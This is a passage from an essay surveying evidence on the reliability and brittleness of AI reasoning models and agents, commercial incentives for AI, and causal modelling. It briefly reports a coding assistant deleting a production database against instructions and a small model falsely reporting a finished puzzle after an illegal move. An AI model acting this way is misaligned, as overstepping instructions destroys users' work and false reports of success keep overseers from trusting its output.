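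Lawsen's clearest point is that some of the river crossings were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, which has no solution, and counted the models' answers as failures. Because the test was faulty, those results are not evidence about the models. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment on solvable cases with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time by repeating the same two crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The impossible cases also do not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

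Lawsen also argues that the models hit limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks. But most models collapsed before nine, and a full solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, as some outputs included a statement that the list would be cut short to keep it from getting too long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. It still broke down at around eight disks, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

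Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though there were few trials. So the models could state the procedure. But the program is a standard student exercise, which a model may reproduce from memory, and the computer that runs it makes the moves without error.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Shojaee and colleagues made. Reasoning models of early 2025 could describe how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably write out a few hundred moves. They seem to have had the ability but used it unreliably, which would explain why giving them the algorithm did not help, since they already had it. Shojaee and colleagues give no human scores for comparison. Many people would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, but they would usually notice that they had reached an impossible position.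 In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model made an illegal move at step 23 of a 127-move puzzle, continued for another 40 moves, and then reported that all the disks had reached their destination.

### Planning and execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which means deciding what steps to take, from execution, which means carrying them out. They argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and the longest task it can complete with probability s is

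H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task about as often. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy makes the task it can complete half the time ten times longer, so progress can appear to have stalled on short tests when it has not.

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But when answering without intermediate steps, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, got the total wrong within 15 turns in half of its runs. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, half of its runs would have stayed correct for 69 turns.

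The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation was getting longer. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen number of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. This may be because a model trained to continue text plausibly continues an error-filled record with further errors. Larger models were just as prone to this, but reasoning models were not. GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn and Claude Sonnet 4 executed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, without intermediate reasoning, failed to execute even four.

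A harness, the ordinary software around a model, can also reduce execution errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To solve it in one run half the time, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move. The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and gave each to a fresh call of the model. They sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded answers that showed warning signs of a mistake. Voting works only where the right answer is the most common one, so the models must have been able to make the individual moves. The method also required people to break the task into steps beforehand, which is much harder when nobody knows how to solve the task.

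### A catalogue of failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many studies and sorts the failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from the way developers design and train language models, and they affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in particular areas where people expect the models to be competent. Robustness issues occur when a model seems to do well but small changes to the question change its answers.

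For example, when a text updates a piece of information several times, earlier values interfere with a model's recall of the latest one much more than they do with a person's. Song and colleagues classify this as a fundamental failure. The limitations they call application-specific include trouble predicting what other people believe, such as what somebody would expect to find in a mislabeled container. Newer models, including the reasoning model o1-mini, pass many standard tests of this kind but still fail after simple changes to them. The types overlap, and Song and colleagues often describe a failure, such as bias from the order of information, as fundamental in its cause and a robustness issue in its effects. They trace this bias partly to the models' design, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

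In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus presents the review by Song and colleagues as proof that spending close to a trillion dollars has not fixed the problem he described in 2012. (He discloses that Noah Goodman, a co-author of the review, once worked at his startup.) The review supports a weaker conclusion. Song and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whether language models reason as people do. A collection of failures does not show how often models fail, and many of the review's examples come from models such as GPT-4 that were already old when it appeared. Researchers have to run the same checks on successive generations of models to find out whether the failures persist.

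### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* in response to incidents such as a Replit coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions not to. An agent's average success rate does not show whether it will succeed on the same task tomorrow or how much damage it does when it fails. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all.

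To measure consistency, they ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does. Two agents can therefore both succeed 60% of the time but score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it always solves, but it cannot predict which runs of the second will fail. Three further measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes, their order, and the cost from run to run.

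Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user decide which results to check. The Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

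To assess safety, Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents broke rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how serious the violations were. A language model judged both, which could introduce errors. They left safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three categories, because an average would hide rare disasters.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 research tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent serves simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Accuracy was significantly higher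 on these 26 than on the full set, and the agents' confidence usually matched their results better, because the faulty answer keys had caused some correct work to be marked wrong.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Even the latest models often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many still did worse when a task was reworded without changing its meaning. The latest models were generally only modestly better at this. Calibration improved noticeably and rule violations became rarer. On GAIA, however, agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse.

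Newer agents can fail less often than older ones with the same robustness score. Suppose rewording tasks cuts one agent's accuracy from 40% to 30% and another's from 80% to 60%. Both score 0.75 for robustness, but the second completes twice as many reworded tasks. An agent also gets full marks for consistency on a task it fails every time. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so other setups could give different results. Still, repeated runs of identical tasks are good evidence that agents use their abilities unreliably, because an agent that solves a task in two of five attempts has some ability to do it.

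### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. Both horizons refer to the time a person would take, which may be much longer than the time the model takes.

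In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Saying that the model can do two days of skilled work may mislead people, because it would fail at such work about half the time. Tasks have to be at least five times shorter before the failure rate drops to one in five.

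The formula from Sinha and colleagues helps explain why the gap is so wide. If errors were equally likely at every step, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon whatever the error rate, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1. For this model that would be about nine and a half hours, well short of METR's figure. Its success rate therefore falls more slowly with task length than it would if accumulated slips were the only cause of failure. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. It may lack particular abilities that the short tasks it fails require, in which case dividing the work into smaller pieces would not be enough. The formula would put the 99% horizon at about eight minutes, but the real figure could be even lower because METR's curve is flatter than the formula assumes.

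## Whether commercial pressure removes brittleness

Customers lose money when an AI system fails, so developers can earn more by making it fail less often. Some people expect this incentive to carry deep learning past its brittleness without any change of method. Their argument has four links:

1. Buyers pay more for systems that do more kinds of work and do it more reliably.
2. Developers spend the revenue on computing power, data and training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and a program scores the result).
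3. This spending produces more general systems.
4. More general systems find more buyers, whose money pays for the next round.

Sales figures can confirm that buyers pay and developers spend. Most of the disagreement is about the technical question of whether that spending produces generality.

### What a reliable step is worth

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle claims that take 100 steps each. By the formula Sinha and colleagues use for long tasks, an agent with 99% accuracy per step settles 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of claims correctly, and one with 99.9% settles 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. We can attach invented dollar figures to these rates: a correct settlement is worth $100 to the insurer, and a botched one costs $50 to find and repair. The less accurate agent is then worth about $5 a claim and the more accurate one about $86, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the agent about 17 times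 as valuable.

The incentive shrinks when customers can easily check results. If a free program could check whether a settlement was correct, the insurer could run the 99% agent again after each failure. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.63⁵), roughly as often as a single attempt by the 99.9% agent. Programmers are often in a similar position because they can run tests on code, but patients who ask for medical advice are not. AI may therefore sell best to customers who can check its results, and these customers have the least need for reliability.

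### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known historical case for relying on computing power. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use more of it overtake methods that depend on human knowledge. Researchers who build in what they know improve results early, but progress then levels off. The built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

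Sutton draws this from four fields. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed edge detectors for networks that learned their own features. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge, mainly search and learning, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects and other agents. Those ideas are close to the intuitive physics and psychology that Lake and colleagues wanted machines to start with.

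Sutton's examples are about peak performance, such as who wins the match, so they do not show that the winning programs were robust. KataGo combines search with self-play, as Sutton recommends, but it still lost to opponents using a ring of stones, a trick that a human could learn. The vision example is also less clear-cut than the others, since Sutton acknowledges that the successful networks kept convolution and certain invariances, which are human assumptions about images.

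Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of the essay's argument, though people often cite it to justify scaling them up. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel from September 2025, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. His more basic objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights to reduce the error, finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that generalises well. When networks do generalise, he said, it is because researchers fiddled with them until they did. The 50 ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained are consistent with his claim about gradient descent, since their ordinary scores were nearly equal but their robustness varied.

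Patel replied that language models had progressed from failing at basic sums to solving Olympiad mathematics, which looks like wider generalisation. Sutton answered that nobody knows what information the models had already received, and that a problem with only one kind of solution cannot show whether a system would choose well among several. These are fair points about Olympiad problems, but they make his claim hard to test on any model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

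Sutton's alternative is an agent that sets itself sub-problems and keeps learning while people use it. He told an audience at MIT in May 2026 that he could not yet show large-scale examples because reliable continual learning is still missing, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Networks can lose what they knew before when they learn something new. Sutton also has a commercial interest in this alternative, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it. His doubts about language models do not support adding explicit knowledge to networks, since he thinks these models already depend too much on what humans know. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

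### Revenue, spending and profit

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it applied to list its shares. It had lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Most of the loss was an accounting charge. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion to convertible notes, which became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026).

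| Anthropic | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Customers that paid at least $100,000 in the year to September | More than 950 | More than 11,900 |
| Spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, first half | $120 million | $3.17 billion |

Anthropic's existing customers also spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu, which gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over 12 months. In the second quarter, revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year before, while the cost of computing and infrastructure was four times as high. Each dollar of revenue therefore required a little over a quarter as much spending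 on computing and infrastructure as it had a year before.

Buyers may well be paying for breadth, but the evidence that they pay for reliability is weaker. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of agents had risen only slightly across successive model releases. Customers may be buying systems that fail fairly often and checking the results themselves. If so, they could still value reliability highly, but the lack of it has not stopped them from buying.

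Developers also spend money they have not yet earned. Kahawatungu adds up Anthropic's contracts for computing power to roughly $637 billion, nearly 14 years of revenue at the second quarter's rate. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a smaller figure of $441 billion for the company's commitments, which it treats as an "asterisk" on the business. The payments will be spread over several years and revenue is growing, but Anthropic warned that its growth could slow. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Investors have therefore funded part of what the argument expects customers to fund, and by October some doubted that returns would come quickly enough.

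There is less evidence that customers are profiting from AI. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating earnings stayed at 37%. Companies may need time to profit from AI, as they did with earlier technologies. If most never do, demand will eventually fall, and so will funding for the next round of training.

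Commercial money does go into building AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry produces over 90% of notable AI models and that the computing power used for such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows about 36-fold in three years.

### Scores on unfamiliar problems

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Its ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, places a system in small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. The foundation measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September.

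GPT-6 Astra's score comes from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. The same model scored 99.9%, 37 percentage points higher, with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. A company that sells the whole product therefore has good reason to improve the harness as well as the model.

Scores have risen similarly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. In July 2025, the best score was about 5% on the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

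These gains are the best evidence that spending produces more general systems. A critic who said in 2025 that networks could not handle such problems would have been wrong within about a year. But neither test measures brittleness, because neither repeats a task under changed conditions. A company can also train its models on many environments of the same type as the test, in which case a high score would show generality within that type but would be weaker evidence of generality outside it.

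Both tests also cover areas where a model can practice quickly. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that the time and expense of a trial largely determine where reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents. In games, mathematics and competitive programming, a computer can try an answer and score it almost at once. A robot can move only as fast as its motors allow, a single step in machine-learning engineering may be a training run that lasts days, and a scientific result may take months to check. Suppose training needs a million attempts and 1,000 of them can run side by side. Training would take about 17 minutes if each attempt lasted a second, but almost three years if each lasted a day.

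Yang wrote in February 2026 that language-model agents had not yet replaced machine-learning engineers. That example may soon be out of date, since Anthropic told investors in October that it was increasingly using AI systems to speed up its own research. Robots that reliably do household chores look further off. As a remedy, Yang proposes training a network to predict the results of actions, then letting agents practise in that simulation. More money would help, but each dollar would buy fewer attempts than in mathematics, and any errors in the network's predictions would carry over to the agents.

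### Buying coverage instead of generality

A company can make its product more reliable without making it more general. Suppose customers make 1,000 kinds of request, 20 of those kinds account for 80% of all requests, and the system fails on 10% of each kind. If the developer collects enough examples to fix the 20 common kinds completely, the overall failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the system still fails on 10% of requests of the other 980 kinds. Fixing a common kind prevents about 200 times as many failures as fixing a rare one. If every kind costs the same to fix, a developer that watches its costs would stop well before fixing them all.

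KataGo's developers made a repair of this kind when they added ring positions to its training games, but attackers then found other rings. Commercial customers would find gaps more slowly than attackers do, but they would still find some whenever their business changed.

General improvements avoid this problem because one change fixes many kinds of request. Larger and broader training sets did this for CLIP, and steadier execution over long tasks helps in almost any subject. The commercial argument works if such improvements stay cheaper than fixing cases one at a time. Sales figures don't show whether a developer has made general improvements or fixed individual cases.

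The economist Joshua Gans explains why users might remain dissatisfied either way. *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (Econlib, 2026) summarises his argument, which relies on the inspection paradox. Passengers wait longer for a bus than the average gap between buses would suggest, because more of them arrive during long gaps than short ones. Suppose a model's knowledge is a set of points along a line, with gaps of 1 and 9 units between them. The average gap is 5 units, but 90% of questions chosen at random fall in the long one, so the average question falls in a gap of 8.2 units. Doubling the number of points evenly halves both gaps, and the average question then falls in a gap of 4.1 units. This is better for the user, but still 64% larger than the new average gap of 2.5. Econlib concludes that firms cannot rely on benchmark scores alone and must pay for human oversight and tests in their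 own field.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving shows how much commercial money can achieve and how hard it is to tell coverage from generality. The consequences of failure are obvious, the market is large, and companies have worked on the problem for many years. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It has expanded city by city, and its engineers map each area in detail before the cars serve it. When a car can't interpret a situation, it can request guidance from remote staff.

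Maps and remote staff are sensible engineering, but a successful launch in a new city that relies on them is not by itself evidence that the driving network has become more general. The map supplies explicit knowledge of the place, and people handle some of the situations that the network cannot. It would be better evidence if each new city needed less mapping and local training than the last, and had fewer requests for help per mile in its first weeks.

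In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the investor Sonya Huang suggested that the newest self-driving companies had trained mostly in simulation and then adjusted their systems for real roads, with good results. Javed, Sutton's co-founder, asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators. He supposed that they had repeatedly found differences between the simulator and the road and corrected them by hand. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen once the car was driving. Neither man denied that the approach works, but on their account engineers do much of the adapting to unfamiliar conditions, so it continues only as long as somebody pays them to do it.

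Large companies can afford this for driving, which is one activity with an enormous market. The same approach would be hard to justify for thousands of smaller activities, and general reasoning is supposed to make it unnecessary.

Nvidia has come closer to what the critics recommend. It trained its Alpamayo driving models on written causal explanations of driving decisions, so that a model links an action such as braking to its cause. Nvidia is therefore investing in causal knowledge, which critics sometimes assume the market will neglect. But because the explanations are training text, a model could learn to write plausible ones without using them to drive. One could test for this by removing the supposed cause of braking, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, from a simulated scene and checking whether the car still brakes.

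### Whether industry narrows the search

Another objection is that companies leave other methods unexplored, so the alternatives may not be ready if deep learning stalls. In Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos complained that the field had become too focused on deep learning and that new students were "very seduced" by it.

Economists have reason to expect this, because a company that keeps an unfashionable method alive pays the full cost, while everyone benefits if the method later proves valuable. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, review several models of this problem and test for narrowing in preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. They collected 1.84 million preprints up to August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used an algorithm to sort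 the words in the abstracts into topics.

They measured diversity in three ways. One looks at how evenly papers are spread over topics. Another, Weitzman's, adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two ideas:

D = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs of different topics, with each pair counted in both orders. The distance is small for topics that often appear in the same papers. With two topics at a distance of 0.8, an even split gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while a 90–10 split gives 0.14.

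The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, as measured by evenness and Rao-Stirling. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, those with company authors were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies published relatively more on language, vision and recommendation systems, and less on symbolic techniques.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them over 2018 to 2020, allowing for how much each had published. Companies still tended to have narrower research, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to show a clear difference. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft alongside MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, so prestige or access to computing power may matter as much as the profit motive. Companies were also over-represented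 in research on adversarial examples, which expose brittleness. Commercial interest seems to have steered effort towards repairing deep learning rather than replacing it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between companies and universities for the years since ChatGPT, but several later studies are relevant. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" rose from fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, under 4% of the total, to 3,720 of 19,800 in 2025, or 19%. But the conferences grew so fast that the number of other papers also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics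 and mathematics hardly changed after 2022.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies attract more citations, cite a more insular literature and favour recent work. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A young researcher who wants to revive an older method would have fewer colleagues to work with and less computing power.

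### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that ideas in AI succeed partly because suitable hardware happens to exist, which she called the hardware lottery. As Klinger and colleagues summarise it, researchers introduced many of the key concepts of deep learning between the 1950s and the 1980s but could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to suit neural networks well. Success then attracted investment in more data and more hardware of the same type, which made deep learning more attractive still.

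Hooker and Sutton interpret much the same history differently. Sutton argues that general methods beat those built on human knowledge because they can use more computation. Hooker argues that a method also needs the right kind of computation, and the cheapest kind may suit some general methods much better than others. Graphics processors are best at performing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A program that reasons with rules may follow a different branch at every step and gain much less from these processors. Its weak results could therefore reflect the available chips as well as the method's merits.

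The chess example complicates this, because the program that beat Kasparov ran on special hardware. Somebody may build the machine a method needs if the method looks promising enough. But an investor would have to believe in the method before it had shown good results, and today's chip makers have hundreds of billions of dollars of orders for chips that run methods that already work.

The hardware lottery weakens the inference that causal and symbolic approaches must be inferior because companies have mostly passed them over, though it gives no reason to think that any particular neglected method would have succeeded. Joshua Tenenbaum, who wanted machines to start with intuitive physics, has compared his own work with backpropagation, which for decades was "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything" until computers became powerful enough. He said in 2017 that his work might need another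 couple of decades.

### What researchers expect from scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report. 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. They answered before the ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath scores of 2026. The question was also narrower than the commercial argument, in which companies can spend money on new training methods and better harnesses as well as larger models.

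People have long disagreed about how far deep learning can go. In the 2019 Axios article, Domingos guessed that deep learning alone could drive another 20 years of advances, though he wanted the field to explore more widely. Frank Chen, an investor, had guessed 40. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the data supported continuing success but that it was impossible to tell how far it would go. Discussing language models at MIT seven years later, Sutton said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will eventually supersede them, according to The Tech.

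## What a causal model adds and whether robust agents need one

Part of the dispute is mathematical, so researchers can work on it without waiting to see which systems succeed commercially. Pearl's criticism that deep learning is curve fitting is a claim about which questions a given kind of data can answer. Theorems now address that claim, as well as what any robust agent must have learned, whatever its design.

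### Seeing, doing and imagining

The full name for a causal model with one equation per variable is a structural causal model. Suppose the doctors at a hospital treat some of the patients who have a certain disease and record who recovers. A simple model of this has three variables, severity S, treatment T and recovery R:

S = f(U₁)

T = g(S, U₂)

R = h(S, T, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's genes or a doctor's habits. S appears in the equation for T because doctors consider severity when they decide whom to treat. An intervention, written do(T = 1), replaces the equation for T with T = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. It represents treating every patient regardless of severity.

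Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. At the first level, seeing, we ask how often treated patients recover, written P(R | T = 1). At the second, doing, we ask how often patients would recover if the hospital treated everybody, written P(R | do(T = 1)). At the third, imagining, we ask what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. A claim about what would have happened is called a counterfactual.

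### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of the patients are severe, and the doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without it. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. (The numbers are invented.) For 100 patients, the records look like this:

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
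| Treated | 20 of 40 recover | 9 of 10 recover | 29 of 50 recover (58%) |
| Untreated | 4 of 10 recover | 32 of 40 recover | 36 of 50 recover (72%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in each group, yet treated patients recover less often overall because most of them were severe cases to begin with.

The chance of any combination of severity, treatment and recovery is P(s) · P(t | s) · P(r | s, t), with one factor for each equation. Intervening on treatment removes the factor P(t | s), because severity no longer affects who gets treated, and keeps the other two. Adding up over the values of severity gives the adjustment formula:

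P(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | s, t) · P(s)

If the hospital treated everybody, 70% would recover (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), compared with 60% if it treated nobody (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5). The observed rates come from the same sum with P(s | t) in place of P(s). Among treated patients, for example, 80% are severe cases, so the observed recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 58%.

This calculation is correct only if severity influences treatment and not the reverse. The same 100 records would fit equally well if nurses had recorded severity a day after treatment and the treatment itself had made many patients' illness severe. Adjusting for severity would then be a mistake, because severity would be an effect of the treatment. The observed rates would be the right ones, so 58% of patients would recover if the hospital treated everybody and 72% if it treated nobody. More records of the same kind could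 not show which explanation is correct, but a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss could.

The example also shows how causal knowledge bears on brittleness. A network trained to predict recovery from treatment alone would learn recovery rates of 58% and 72%. At a new hospital that treated a random half of its patients, the true rates would be 70% and 60%, so each prediction would be off by 12 points and the network would favour the worse option. Somebody with the causal model would only have to change the equation for treatment. A network that received severity as an input would also keep working, because the recovery rates within each group stay the same, but it takes causal knowledge to be sure which inputs a network needs.

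A shift may change only one or two of a causal model's equations, so the model might also adapt to it with less new data. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) examined this for systems with one cause and one effect. The causal model adapted much faster when the intervention was on the cause.

Even a perfect trial can leave counterfactual questions unanswered, such as whether a severe patient who recovered with treatment would have recovered without it. In two possible models, each patient has a number U₃ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the first, severe patients recover with treatment if U₃ is below 0.5 and without it if U₃ is below 0.4. This patient's number must be below 0.5, so there is an 80% chance that it is also below 0.4 and the patient would have recovered anyway. The second model has the same rule for treated patients, but untreated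 severe patients recover if U₃ is above 0.6, so this patient would certainly not have recovered without treatment. Both models predict recovery rates of 50% with treatment and 40% without it in any trial on severe patients, so no such trial can show which model is right.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, shows that for almost every structural causal model, even complete data from one level are not enough to answer some questions at a higher level without added assumptions. "Almost every" here means that if a model's probabilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero.

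With suitable assumptions, data from a lower level can still be enough to answer particular questions. The adjustment formula made it possible to use passive records to answer a question about doing, given that severity came first and that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. Under assumptions about the mathematical form of the equations, the data can sometimes show which of two variables is the cause.

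The theorem therefore supports Pearl's charge against a network that learns only from passive records and has no such assumptions. Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that it does not support the charge against every learned system. An agent's own actions are interventions, so it can collect data on their effects. Acting well may also require less than answering every causal question. A doctor choosing between two treatments has to know which works better, but not necessarily by how much or how the disease works.

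Language models are a less obvious case. They learn from text, but some of that text reports experiments. If a model reads that 70% of patients recovered in the treated group of a randomised trial and 60% in the other group, it has received the answer to a question about doing without carrying out an experiment. The theorem limits what a model can infer from the hospital's records, and a trial report contains information that those records lack. However, a model might repeat the report without being able to apply it to a new case, so researchers have to test language models' causal reasoning directly.

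### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of shifts in conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. They measure how well it copes by its regret, which is how far its average payoff falls short of the best achievable. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

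The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. In a simple case, an agent has to bet on rain or no rain and picks whichever is likelier. An experimenter forces rain with probability q, tells the agent so, and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r. The agent bets on no rain when q is 0 and switches when the total chance reaches one half, so

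r = (½ − q) / (1 − q)

If the agent switches at q = 2/7, the experimenter can work out, without observing the weather, that the natural chance of rain is (3/14) / (5/7) = 30%.

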